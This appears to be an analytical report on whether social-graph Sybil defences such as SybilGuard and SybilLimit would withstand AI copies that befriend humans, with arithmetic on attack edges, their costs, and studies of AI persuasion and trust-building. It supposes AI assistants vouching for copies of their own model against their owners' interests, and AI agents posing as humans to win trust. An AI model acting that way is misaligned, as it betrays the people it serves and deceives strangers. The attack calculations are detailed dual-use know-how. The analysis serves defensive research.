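Despite such lapses, Levien reported very little spam or trolling after about 18 months, when the site had over 1,000 active accounts. He called this strong anecdotal evidence for his metric. It is weaker evidence that the metric can withstand a determined attack, since he does not say how many people tried one. *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, a later book chapter about the site, concludes that its metrics met their goals, but stresses that the assumptions behind a trust metric have to match how people use it.

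### Does it matter if copies are loyal?

Supporting one another reliably doesn't make copies more dangerous than ordinary fake accounts. A thousand fake accounts belonging to one person already do this, since that person decides what all of them do. Yu and colleagues' SybilGuard treats all malicious users as if one adversary controlled them. In SybilLimit, that adversary can also add any edges it likes among its own identities.

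Both proofs hold even if every Sybil identity vouches for all the others. Copies that always vouch for one another therefore don't, by doing so, make the attack any stronger than the one these schemes were designed to withstand.

Copies with some independence could be less reliable accomplices than fake accounts. Yu and colleagues mention a proposal by Margolin and others to pay Sybil identities that expose others. A copy might accept the money, or it might refuse to lie even without being paid.

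Loyalty could help in one way, by increasing *g*. Suppose 1,000 honest people let AI assistants, all instances of one model, manage their accounts and decide whom to vouch for. If the assistants favour other instances of their model, they may vouch for an attacker's copies, and each such vouch adds an attack edge even though no human has been fooled.

The result would be worse if the assistants followed all the attacker's instructions. SybilLimit counts an honest account that the attacker fully controls as a Sybil identity, so all its links to other honest accounts become attack edges. At 24 friends per account, as in the simulated network, that could mean 24,000 attack edges.

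There is little direct evidence on whether AI assistants would vouch for copies of themselves. Studies of self-preference have found that language models often grade their own writing higher than comparable writing by others. An assistant with this bias might judge a message from another instance of its model too favorably. But it may only prefer a familiar style, and vouching falsely for a stranger goes much further than liking the stranger's message.

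Agents with similar tasks may find it useful to cooperate whatever model they run on, so seeing instances of one model work together wouldn't show that they favour their own kind. A more direct test would give assistants different owners and ask them which strangers to vouch for. Only some of the strangers would be instances of the same model as the assistant, but there would be equally good reasons to trust all of them. If the assistants vouched for their own kind more often, even against their owners' interests, designers would have to count people's assistants as possible sources of attack edges.

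## How many links to humans would copies need?

SybilGuard and SybilLimit protect a network only if *g*, the number of links between honest and fake accounts, stays small. A human attacker has limited time to make friends, which helps keep *g* small, but each AI copy can use its own time to make friends.

SybilGuard's secret keys between friends don't prevent this. Malory's identities all share one edge to Alice only because Alice knows she has made one friend. If two copies phone Alice under different names and get to know her separately, she will agree on a secret key with each, which creates two attack edges.

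If *N* copies each befriend *f* humans, then

*g* = *N* × *f*.

Human attackers can also increase *g* by working together. If each had 25 honest friends, as in the SybilGuard simulation, creating 100,000 attack edges would take 4,000 conspirators, and someone would have to recruit them all and keep them loyal. An attacker using AI copies would also need 4,000 of them, but would only have to run them.

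The theorems still hold if copies exist, because their proofs apply to any attacker. But putting the larger *g* into the formulas gives much weaker guarantees.

In *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure* (2016), Schonebeck, Snook and Yu replaced the scarcity assumption, which they called the "edge-limiting assumption", with a weaker one. In their model, a random fraction of honest users will link to anyone, and the rest refuse all Sybil identities. An attacker can identify the gullible users and make unlimited links to them. Schonebeck and colleagues call the guarantees of SybilGuard and SybilLimit "empty" in this setting.

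SybilLimit's theorem supports the same conclusion. It requires *g* to be of smaller order than *n*/log *n*. If a fixed share of honest people befriend copies, *g* grows in proportion to *n*, so it eventually exceeds *n*/log *n*, however small the share. But that might not happen until the network is far larger than the world's population, so the simulations are a better guide for networks of realistic size.

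### One honest person in ten

Yu and colleagues increased the number of attack edges in four networks until SybilLimit accepted as many Sybil identities as there were honest people. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Network | Honest people | Friendships among them | Attack edges at parity | Honest people per attack edge | Attack edges as a share of friendships |
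|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial network | 1,000,000 | 10,935,294 | about 100,000 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Friendster | 932,512 | 7,835,974 | about 100,000 | 9 | 1.3% |
| LiveJournal | 900,822 | 8,737,636 | about 100,000 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Researchers with joint papers | 106,002 | 625,932 | about 5,000 | 21 | 0.8% |

In the three large networks, Sybil identities match honest people in number once there is about one friendship with a copy for every ten honest people. That is a small addition, since the average person in these networks has between 17 and 22 friends. The friendships with copies don't have to be spread evenly. If 2% of a million people befriended five copies each and the rest befriended none, there would still be 100,000 attack edges.

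SybilGuard could accept as many copies as people once there are about 500 attack edges (links between humans and copies), or one for every 2,000 people. At 15,000, or one for every 67 people, more than half of its routes enter the Sybil region, and its guarantees no longer hold.

Many systems would fail before copies were as numerous as honest people. If a system can tolerate hostile members only while they make up less than a third of the total, half a million Sybil identities are enough to break one with a million honest members. If SybilLimit accepted ten Sybil identities per attack edge, it would let in half a million once 50,000 honest people, or one in twenty, had each befriended a copy.

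Only some of the attacker's identities have to be running copies. Suppose 2,000 copies have 50 human friends each, which makes 100,000 attack edges. The other 998,000 Sybil identities can be bare accounts linked to the copies, with no AI model behind them until it is time to vote. If SybilLimit accepts *s* identities per attack edge, parity among *n* honest people takes

*N* = *n* / (*s* × *f*)

active copies. With *n* at a million, *s* at 10 and *f* at 50, that is 2,000.

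The attacker could instead run every identity as a copy with human friends of its own. If *N* copies average *f* human friends each, SybilLimit allows about 10 × *N* × *f* identities, so its limit has no effect unless *f* is below a tenth. A better protocol based on mixing time would not help much. Every such protocol has to let in the small groups in Yu and colleagues' lower-bound proof, and a copy with one human friend is like one of those groups.

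### An earlier, more hopeful estimate

Yu, Gibbons and Kaminsky, who designed SybilLimit, projected in their 2007 *Brief Announcement* that it would tolerate around 2.5 million attack edges in a network of a million people, so an attacker would need an average of 2.5 trust relations with each honest user. In experiments published a year later, parity came at about 100,000 attack edges, 25 times fewer.

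The earlier figure was probably an extrapolation. The announcement gives SybilGuard's tolerance as around 2,500 attack edges, the largest number in SybilGuard's simulations. Asymptotically, SybilLimit tolerates √*n* times as many. For a million people √*n* is 1,000, and 2,500 × 1,000 is 2.5 million. But at 2,500 attack edges, SybilGuard's limit already allowed nearly five Sybil identities per honest person. At SybilLimit's measured rate of about ten Sybil identities per attack edge, 2.5 million attack edges would let in 25 million.

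An attacker using copies would have to win over people who are wary of strangers to make 2.5 links with every honest person, but it can make 100,000 links without approaching nine people in ten.

### Why a cap on friendships doesn't prevent this

SybilGuard caps each honest participant at about 30 edges to limit how many attack edges an attacker can gain from a hijacked account. With that cap, an attacker would have to hijack more than 3,300 accounts to reach 100,000 attack edges.

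Yu and colleagues considered SybilGuard more effective against malicious strangers than against hijacked accounts, because strangers, unlike hijacked accounts, first have to make friends. If copies can make friends easily, this advantage disappears.

The cap on friends leaves plenty of room for copies. In a network of a million people who average 24 friends and may have up to 30, six million places are unused. SybilLimit reaches parity when copies fill 100,000 of these, or one in sixty. A cap could prevent parity by itself only if it left fewer than 100,000 places unused, which is less than one for every ten people.

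Applying the cap to the copies doesn't help either, because it limits *f* but not *N*. If each copy can have at most 30 human friends, 3,334 copies are enough for 100,000 attack edges. If the cap is five, it takes 20,000 copies.

### When the attack stops showing

Parity measures how many Sybil identities get past one protocol. All these protocols rely on the thin cut around the Sybil region, so another measure is how many attack edges it takes before that cut no longer stands out from other cuts in the graph.

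The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group that has no more than half of the graph's volume. It therefore measures the thinnest cut anywhere in the graph. Alvisi and colleagues proved a theorem about how an attacker can keep it from falling much. Suppose the honest region has *m* edges and conductance φ. The attacker builds a Sybil region whose conductance is at least φ and which has between φ*m* and *m* edges. It then joins the two regions with randomly placed attack edges, which are more likely to go to people who already have many friends. If the number of attack edges is between

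φ × *m* × log(1/φ)

and *m*, then with high probability the conductance of the combined graph is at least a constant fraction of φ. (The theorem also requires φ*m* to be at least of order log *n*.)

For their Facebook network, which had 816,886 edges and a conductance of 0.020, the formula gives 0.020 × 816,886 × 3.9 (with natural logarithms), or about 64,000 attack edges, about one per honest user. A longer version of the work, *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, uses the volume instead of *m*, which doubles the result. The theorem ignores constant factors, so both results only indicate the rough scale.

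Alvisi and colleagues ran their duplicate-network test on Facebook and three other networks. Honest users accepted 1% of the attacker's proposed links in a weak attack and 10% in a strong one. The links per user in the table are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Network | Conductance before | Weak attack: links per honest user | Conductance | Strong attack: links per honest user | Conductance |
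|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.020 | 0.13 | 0.005 | 1.28 | 0.020 |
| Researchers with joint papers (2011) | 0.016 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.031 |
| Epinions, a review site | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.027 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 0.048 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.053 |

In the other three networks, as on Facebook, the weak attack lowered the conductance sharply. The strong attack raised it above its original level, with only about four links for every ten honest users. These results came from single runs, but Alvisi and colleagues later averaged twenty runs on each of nine networks. The strong attack left conductance above its original level in eight of them, including Facebook, where it averaged 0.031. The exception was the network of researchers, where it ended at 0.013.

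The Facebook numbers show why the drop disappears. In the weak attack, 8,119 edges left the duplicate, whose volume was 1,641,891. Its conductance was 0.005, the same as the whole graph's, so the cut around the attacker was the thinnest one. In the strong attack, 81,434 edges left the duplicate, whose volume was 1,715,206, for a conductance of 0.047. The whole graph's conductance was only 0.020, so some group of ordinary users, or its duplicate, was more cut off from the rest than the Sybil region was.

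By the same arithmetic, the duplicate's conductance reaches 0.020 at about 33,000 attack edges, or roughly one for every two honest users. The theorem requires more because it covers every possible group, including mixtures of honest users and Sybil identities.

Protocols can become inaccurate before then. On Facebook, Alvisi and colleagues found that SybilLimit separated honest users from Sybil identities very well when there was one attack edge for every 100 honest friendships, but its accuracy fell quickly as attack edges increased.

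### The conductance of a group of copies

Suppose each of *N* copies has *f* human friends and links to *d* other copies. The number of edges leaving the group is *Nf*, and the group's volume is *N*(*f* + *d*), so its conductance is

*Nf* / *N*(*f* + *d*) = *f* / (*f* + *d*).

The number of copies cancels out, so a million copies are no easier to spot than a thousand, provided that each copy has the same number of human friends and the same number of copy friends in both cases. The table gives the conductance for several combinations.

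| Links to other copies (*d*) | 1 human friend each | 5 human friends each | 50 human friends each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.500 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.048 |

The group becomes more visible down each column, as the copies vouch for more of one another, and less visible across each row, as they gain human friends. In the last row, all thousand copies vouch for one another, and each needs about 20 human friends for the group to reach Facebook's conductance of 0.020. If each copy had links to only ten others, the group would need one human friend for every five copies.

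In general, a group of copies is no more cut off than a network of conductance φ already allows if

*f* ≥ φ × *d* / (1 − φ).

With φ = 0.020 and *d* = 26, the average number of friends in the Facebook network, that comes to about one friendship with a human for every two copies.

The attacker can choose *d* freely, since it can add or leave out links between copies at will. It still needs some of these links to bring in idle accounts that have no human friends. Yu and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than five friends from their networks before testing SybilLimit, so suppose every Sybil identity has five links to other Sybil identities. At parity, the Sybil identities average 0.1 human friends each. Their conductance is then 0.1/5.1, or about 0.02, so even a group of mostly idle accounts can have a cut no thinner than the one already in the Facebook network.

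If copies don't link to one another at all, *d* is zero and the conductance is 1, the highest possible value. Alvisi and colleagues simulated such an attack on their Facebook graph, giving each Sybil identity many honest friends. They measured how often five defences ranked a random honest person above a random Sybil identity. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. SybilLimit did it 45% of the time, SybilGuard 44%, and the best of the five 49%.

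A large *g* doesn't always have this effect. In another test on the same graph, with 50,000 attack edges and 10,000 Sybil identities, two of the five defences still separated the Sybil identities from honest users almost perfectly. The attack edges came from honest accounts that the experimenters had relabelled as Sybil. At 26 friends per account, fewer than 2,000 accounts would have held all 50,000 edges, leaving the other roughly 8,000 Sybil identities with no honest friends. Copies that each make their own friends would look more like the isolated identities in the first test.

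### What the links would cost

Let *p* be the average price of one trusted link, including the computing time spent on people who say no. Making *g* links then costs *g* × *p*. If an attempt costs 50 cents and one in ten succeeds, *p* is $5. (All the prices here are invented.)

If each link lets in *s* Sybil identities, and each accepted identity is worth *v* to the attacker, the total gain is *g* × *s* × *v*. The attack pays when

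*g* × *s* × *v* > *g* × *p*, or simply *s* × *v* > *p*.

SybilLimit accepts about 10 identities per link (*s*), so a $5 link pays off if each accepted identity is worth more than 50 cents. If the price of a link (*p*) and the value of an identity (*v*) stay constant, a profitable attack remains profitable when repeated a hundred thousand times. For a human attacker, *p* rises once they run out of time and have to recruit others. For copies, *p* may stay constant for much longer, because each additional copy costs about as much to run as the last.

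The value *v* may not be constant, though. In a vote, Sybil identities may be worth nothing until there are enough of them to win. The attacker then has to compare the value of winning with the cost of parity, which is

(*n* / *s*) × *p*.

At $5 per link, parity in the million-person network costs about $500,000 against SybilLimit and $2,500 against SybilGuard. A protocol that accepted only one identity per attack edge would raise this to $5 million. A protocol could hardly accept fewer than one, because a copy linked to one honest person can look just like a newcomer who knows only one person. Beyond that point, a defence of this type can make the attack more expensive only by raising *p*, the price of each link to a human.

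## Were links between real and fake accounts scarce before AI?

Attackers could connect fake Facebook accounts to real people with little effort long before they could use language models. *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (Bilge, Strufe and colleagues, 2009) measured how readily people accepted friend requests from fake accounts run by a script.

### Friend requests from fake accounts

Bilge's team created a second account for each of five Facebook users, with their permission, using the user's name and photograph. A program then sent friend requests from each copy to everyone on the original account's friend list. The team also made five accounts with invented names and pictures of arbitrary people, and sent requests from these to the same people. The requests went to 705 people in all and carried no personal message.

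More than 60% of people accepted each cloned account, and about 90% accepted one of them. Four of the five invented accounts had acceptance rates below 30%. The fifth reached 40%, probably because its picture showed a good-looking woman. *SybilDefender* (Wei, Xu and colleagues) summarises the result for invented accounts as an acceptance rate of around 20%.

Cloning also worked across websites. Five users of XING, a business network popular in German-speaking countries, let the researchers copy their profiles to LinkedIn, where they had no account. The program found 78 of their 443 contacts on LinkedIn, and 44 of the 78 accepted the clones' contact requests.

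A clone benefits from people's trust in the person it copies, so its success is weak evidence of how people treat strangers. The invented accounts are closer to ordinary Sybil identities. At an acceptance rate of 20%, they need about five requests for each link, and a script can send requests with almost no effort.

The main obstacle was the CAPTCHA, which the program solved often enough to keep going. Bilge and colleagues estimated that an attacker with 10,000 hijacked computers could send 70,000 friend requests a day. If people accepted 20% of them, the attacker would gain 14,000 links a day. In a million-person network, SybilLimit accepts as many Sybil identities as honest people once there are about 100,000 attack edges. This attacker would create that many in just over a week. Facebook had over 150 million active users. At the same ratio of one link for every ten people, the attacker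 would need 15 million links, which would take about three years if Facebook did nothing to stop the attack.

Facebook's defences may not have been much of an obstacle, though. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2012) ran a group of socialbots, programs that control an account and imitate a human user, on Facebook for eight weeks. According to a blog post by Vircom, an email security company, the 102 bots had attractive profile pictures and posted status updates to seem more human. One piece of software directed them all and used people's tendency to befriend the friends of their friends, so each person who accepted a bot could make the next request more convincing.

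Boshmaf and colleagues report a success rate of up to 80% for bots' friend requests on Facebook, whose security system was not effective enough at detecting or stopping the bots. The 80% is a maximum, so it can't be used to calculate the average number of requests needed per link. But if shared friends do make people more willing to accept, that number falls as the attack goes on.

### Did the fake accounts link to one another?

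SybilGuard and SybilLimit look for a large cluster of Sybil identities connected to honest users by only a few links, called attack edges. In 2011, Yang and colleagues studied fake accounts that attackers had created on Renren, a Chinese social network. According to Alvisi and colleagues, Yang's team found no such clusters; the fake accounts were isolated from one another, and each had many links to honest users.

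These attackers didn't bother with mutual vouching, probably because an account on an ordinary social network doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. They would have had more reason to link their accounts in a system that admits people by vouches. But they already had links to real accounts, which the defences assume to be scarce. Alvisi's team used Renren as the model for one of its simulated attacks, and all five defences did worse than guessing in that simulation.

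The fake accounts on Renren gave themselves away in other ways. People turned down their friend requests more often than they turned down those of real users. And because the accounts picked their targets at random, their friends seldom knew one another. Yang's team suggested reporting any account that met both of these conditions:

- people had accepted fewer than half of its friend requests;
- fewer than one in a hundred of the possible pairs among its friends were friends with each other.

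This rule caught more than 98% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real users.

An attacker who knows the rule can get round it by sending friend requests to its own accounts, which always accept. Suppose a fake account sends 100 requests to honest users and ten accept. To bring its acceptance rate up to 50%, it needs another 80 requests that all succeed, since 90 out of 180 is half. It then has eight links to other fake accounts for each link to an honest person. (Alvisi and colleagues prove a slightly looser limit, of seven to one.)

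The check therefore pushes attackers to build the clusters that SybilLimit was designed to find, which is why Alvisi's team recommend using several kinds of defence together. But the check works only while people refuse most requests from fake accounts. The cloned profiles on Facebook had acceptance rates above 60%, so they would have passed the acceptance-rate part of the rule without linking to any other fake.

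### Are honest people one well-connected group?

The defences also assume that the honest region is fast mixing. Yu cites proofs that this is true of several versions of Kleinberg's model, a standard artificial social network in which people have nearby friends and a few distant ones. SybilLimit also worked well on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a network of researchers.

In 2010 Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured the mixing times of real social networks, and their results suggested that many mix more slowly than SybilLimit's designers had assumed. Other researchers found support for the assumption, sometimes in the same data. According to Yu, much of the disagreement arose because researchers who found fast mixing, unlike those who found slow mixing, had usually removed people with few friends before measuring.

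People with few friends matter because many of them belong to small groups on the outskirts of the network. In work that Yu discusses, Leskovec and colleagues found that large social networks often have a well-connected core surrounded by "whiskers", groups of around 100 people joined to the core by a single edge. If each person in a whisker has ten friends, the group's volume is 1,000 and its conductance is 0.001. A random walk starting in a whisker will typically take hundreds of steps to get out, but SybilLimit's routes are only about ten steps long.

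Yu replies that mixing time measures the worst case, which is how long a walk from the worst starting point takes to reach even the worst-connected part of the network. SybilLimit might need its routes to mix only within the core, in which case its guarantee could still hold for people there. But the core may contain only half of the network, and a whisker of honest people still looks like a small group of Sybil identities.

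*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed that larger groups have the same problem. It compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp by turning each scheme's decisions into a ranking of participants, from the first it would accept to the last. On an artificial network of two communities of 256 people each, the four rankings differed within each community, but all of them put the trusted participant's own community first. In effect, the schemes were finding the community around the trusted participant and treating everyone else as suspect.

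Viswanath's team then tested what this does to honest people in other communities. They attached 256 Sybil identities, through 40 randomly placed attack edges, to an artificial network of 512 honest people with about 3,900 friendships. They repeated the test after rearranging more and more of the friendships, so that the honest people gradually split into two halves while everyone kept the same number of friends. By the end, only five friendships joined the two halves, and the schemes could barely tell honest people from Sybil identities.

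About 20 of the 40 attack edges would lead into the trusted participant's half, while only five friendships connected that half to the other. The Sybil identities were therefore better connected to the trusted participant's half than the honest people in the other half were.

Real networks showed the same pattern. The researchers attached Sybil identities to eight of them, with one attack edge for every 20 honest friendships. They compared the schemes' accuracy with each network's modularity, which measures how far friendships are concentrated within groups. Modularity is zero when friendships are no more grouped than chance would produce, and it ranged from 0.28 to 0.79 in these eight networks. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.81, so the schemes did much worse on networks with strong communities.

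If these schemes are really detecting communities, an ordinary community-detection algorithm might work as well. Viswanath and colleagues tried one that starts from a trusted participant and keeps adding whichever neighbour gives the group the lowest conductance, and it did about as well as the purpose-built schemes. But Alvisi and colleagues showed how to defeat it with two attack edges. The attacker arranges the Sybil identities in a chain, links each to the two before it and the two after it, and joins the first two to the same honest person. If that person's friends all have at least four friends of their own, the algorithm follows the chain and admits every Sybil identity.

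### The cost of removing people with few friends

Alvisi and colleagues tested how much SybilLimit depends on both assumptions. They had it rank every identity in a network from the viewpoint of a trusted participant, then measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of identities in the top part of the ranking that belong to honest people. Recall is the share of all honest people who appear there. If a network has 1,000 honest people and the top 1,000 places contain 950 of them and 50 Sybil identities, precision and recall are both 95%.

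With one attack edge for every 100 honest friendships, SybilLimit did very well on Facebook, the review site Epinions and Wikipedia discussions when Alvisi's team first removed people with few friends. It did almost as well on Facebook without this step. It did poorly on the network of researchers either way, though the step helped. The team suspect that slow mixing caused the poor results.

Removing everyone with fewer than five friends can leave others below that number, so the process repeats until everyone left has at least five. The table shows the effect on the four networks. The shares are calculated from the researchers' counts, and the conductances are rounded.

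| Network | People before | People after | Share removed | Conductance before | Conductance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Researchers with joint papers (2011) | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Epinions | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Only the Wikipedia network became much better connected, and it lost 79,048 of its 92,117 members. SybilLimit in effect treats everyone it removes as a Sybil identity. In the network of researchers, this would exclude nearly three-quarters of the people while barely increasing conductance.

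Yu considers this criticism unfair. SybilLimit's designers meant the limit as a rule for joining, so a real system would ask each newcomer to make about five links, and most people would presumably do so. Anyone with fewer would be a "trial user", whom other participants would not accept as honest. Trial users could still decide whom to trust by adopting the judgements of one regular user they know, for example to find honest people to store their backups.

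This works better for a backup service than for a vote, because a trial user can see which votes to count but can't cast one that others will count. The rule is also harder for honest newcomers to meet than for an attacker, who can freely link each Sybil identity to five others. A newcomer who knows few users and needs five links has a reason to accept people they hardly know. But Yu points out that people close to attack edges may lose SybilLimit's protection, which is a reason not to.

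### Would stronger ties have been scarce?

Yu's main defence is that Facebook was the wrong network to study. SybilLimit's theory concerns strong trust between people who know each other in real life, and Yu agrees that Facebook friendships are too weak for this. He thinks researchers should study each kind of network separately to see whether attack edges, the links between real and fake accounts, are hard to make.

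SybilLimit's rule that friends agree on a secret key outside the system would have stopped many of the attacks described above. Someone who telephones a friend to agree on a key will discover that the friend never opened a second account. An invented account run by a simple script couldn't have taken the call. The experiments on Facebook therefore show that a system can't get scarce links by importing people's online friends, but they don't refute the scarcity assumption as SybilLimit states it.

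But there is little direct evidence that strong ties are scarce for an attacker either. Yu notes that researchers had few datasets of such ties and could not tell from them how many an attacker would gain by trying. He suggests finding the strong ties within an online network by looking for interactions that suggest real trust, such as regular conversations about private matters or a video call. He adds that a convincing test would require a large study of users.

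Wei and colleagues used a simpler method. They built a Facebook application that asked users to mark each of their contacts as "Friend" or "Stranger", where a stranger was someone they had hardly any impression of. The 214 participants had 118 contacts on average and rated an average of 19.8% as strangers, or about 23 contacts each. The survey took about four minutes, and about three-quarters of participants said they would be willing to rate their contacts if it helped defend against malicious users.

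This supports Yu's view that a Facebook friendship often involves no trust, and shows that sorting contacts takes little effort, at least for people paid to answer a survey. But it doesn't show that sorting would remove fake accounts, because nobody checked which contacts were fake. A cloned profile uses a real friend's name, so the people it fooled would probably mark it as a friend.

Wei's team also proposed counting only friendships in which the two people have interacted. In a Facebook dataset they used, about 3.1 million people had 28.4 million friendships but only 17.6 million recorded wall posts and photo comments. Even if each of these was between a different pair of friends, 38% of the friendships would have had no recorded activity. Removing those friendships would leave more honest people with fewer than five links. Wei's team also admitted that socialbots can create activity,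 and Bilge's team had already seen people write to cloned accounts as if they were their real friends.

Relying on strong ties may also make the other assumption harder to meet. Yu counts co-authorship networks among the strong-trust networks, and SybilLimit did worst on a co-authorship network in Alvisi's tests. The two networks with the highest modularity in Viswanath's study were scientific collaborations in relativity (0.79) and high-energy physics (0.69), compared with 0.28 for a Facebook network of undergraduates.

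This is suggestive at best, since a Facebook network of graduate students was close behind the two collaborations, at 0.64. Joint papers also create tight groups automatically, because everyone on a paper is linked to everyone else on it.

Some evidence from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, supports the defences. In 2012 Cao and colleagues reported using a system called SybilRank there. It starts short random walks from several trusted users and ranks every account by how often the walks reach it, adjusted for its number of friends. Alvisi and colleagues report that it uncovered large clusters of fake accounts, arranged in simple patterns such as stars and trees, with a limited number of links to honest users. Such links were therefore scarce for these attackers, even though Tuenti recorded ordinary online friendships.

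Cao's team also said that some of the remaining accounts were fake, but confidentiality prevented them from saying how many. Their method looks for groups of accounts with few links to the rest of the network, so it will mostly find fakes in such groups. Its success at Tuenti therefore doesn't show that Tuenti had few fakes like those on Renren, which were well connected to real users but not to one another.

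Íntegro, a later system described in 2015, also found many fake accounts at Tuenti. It is designed to handle attackers who have made more links to real users. It predicts which honest users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts and gives their links less weight before it ranks anyone. This can help only if the people who befriend fakes differ from other users in a way a program can detect.

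## Can AI systems win human trust cheaply and at scale?

The scripts behind older fake accounts could send friend requests but could hardly hold a conversation. Language models can talk to thousands of people at once, so they might also win the strong, personal trust that Yu expects attackers to have little of.

How an attack edge is made depends on the system. On Facebook, someone only has to accept a friend request. In SybilGuard, they have to trust the other person enough to agree on a secret key, and a stricter system might require them to vouch that the other person is distinct from everyone else. People may do one of these things and refuse the others. The recent experiments below measured whether people follow an AI on a simulated social network, how much they trust it as a chat partner, and whether they do what it asks, but none asked anyone to vouch that their partner was a distinct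 person.

### Trust in a chat partner

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends a stranger online over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 adults chatted on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners, a trained human and an AI agent. Participants did not know that either partner was an AI. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. It wrote short messages with occasional typos, waited before replying and went offline at night.

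At the end of the week, participants trusted the AI more on a combined score from several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. It was not statistically significant for reliability (p = 0.076), which is closer to what a vouch requires and was measured with questions about, for example, whether the partner would keep a promise or turn up to a meeting.

An AI that contacts strangers would probably win trust less easily than in this study. Participants had agreed to talk to both partners, who introduced themselves as part of the study team, whereas most people can ignore a stranger's first message. But the human partners had only six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. The sample was also small and came mostly from one university's community and networks.

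*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter test with 492 students. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner, then rated on a nine-point scale how close they felt. Some of the partners' answers came from people and others from PaLM 2, an older Google model.

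When students believed their partner was human and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI than to the humans, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. With small talk, the humans scored higher, at 4.33 against 3.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more emotion and more talk of itself and other people, which may explain why students felt closer to it.

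The researchers had the AI invent six fictional students and answer every question in advance, in a single session. They reused those answers throughout the experiment, so the AI never responded to what the real students wrote. An attacker could reuse text in the same way, so creating some initial closeness may take almost no computing. But feeling close to someone after 15 minutes is much less than being willing to vouch for them.

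### Doing what the partner asks

On the last day of the WhatsApp study, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, so the apps may explain some of the gap.

Stronger evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group who chatted about something unrelated, while those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more than the control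 group.

The AI raised three times as much extra money as the fundraisers, but this exaggerates what it might achieve with vouches, because a vouch is usually a yes-or-no decision, while donations can vary in size. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. People were also asked for less than £1 and did not have to make any claim about their partner.

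The other three experiments tested whether AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could change people's views on British policy issues. In the first two of these experiments, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 9.7 for the debaters who returned after coaching. These results are only indirect evidence about attack edges, since someone can accept an argument without trusting whoever made it. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on people's attitudes did not correlate with its effects on their actions.

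Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A copy pretending to be human would have to keep to a similar speed and length. But copies as persuasive as elite debaters would be good enough for an attacker who could run thousands of them.

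The effects also faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect after about four and a half months. This fading may not matter much to an attacker, because a vouch can stay in the trust graph long after the person who gave it has lost interest.

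### Accepting a link

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing friend requests. The 1,265 participants judged political claims over three rounds, saw how others had judged them, and chose whose answers to see again. In one version, one of the accounts was a bot based on GPT-4o-mini that tailored its arguments to each participant.

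Of the participants who saw the bot, 70.2% followed it at least once. About 38% followed it in all three rounds and another 32% in one or two, so on average they followed it in between 49% and 60% of rounds. That is at best slightly more than the 50% expected by chance, because they had to follow three of the six accounts they saw in each round. Following an account in this experiment also created no obligation and required no trust.

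Evidence from real platforms is thinner. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) describes an experiment that used AI-generated content to persuade Reddit users without their consent and caused a public backlash. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, DiResta describes how Meta acted against STOIC, an Israeli company that posted AI-generated comments from accounts posing as students, African Americans and Canadian locals. Both cases involved posts or comments rather than friend requests, so the most direct evidence on friend requests is still the acceptance rates for scripted bots, which range from about 20% to 80% but predate these models.

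### The price of a trusted link

None of these studies measured what it costs to obtain a vouch. The WhatsApp study does, however, describe its agent in enough detail to estimate the cost of a week's conversation. Before each reply, the model read its instructions, summaries of previous days and the recent messages. It then wrote 10 to 30 words. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. Suppose that:

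- the agent sends 50 replies a day for seven days, or 350 in all;
- it reads 4,000 tokens and writes 30 for each reply;
- a million tokens cost $3 to read and $15 to write, which is in the range of commercial prices in 2025;
- other tasks, such as writing summaries and deciding when to restart a conversation, double the total.

The agent then reads 1.4 million tokens for $4.20 and writes 10,500 for about 16 cents. Doubling the total gives about $9 for the week.

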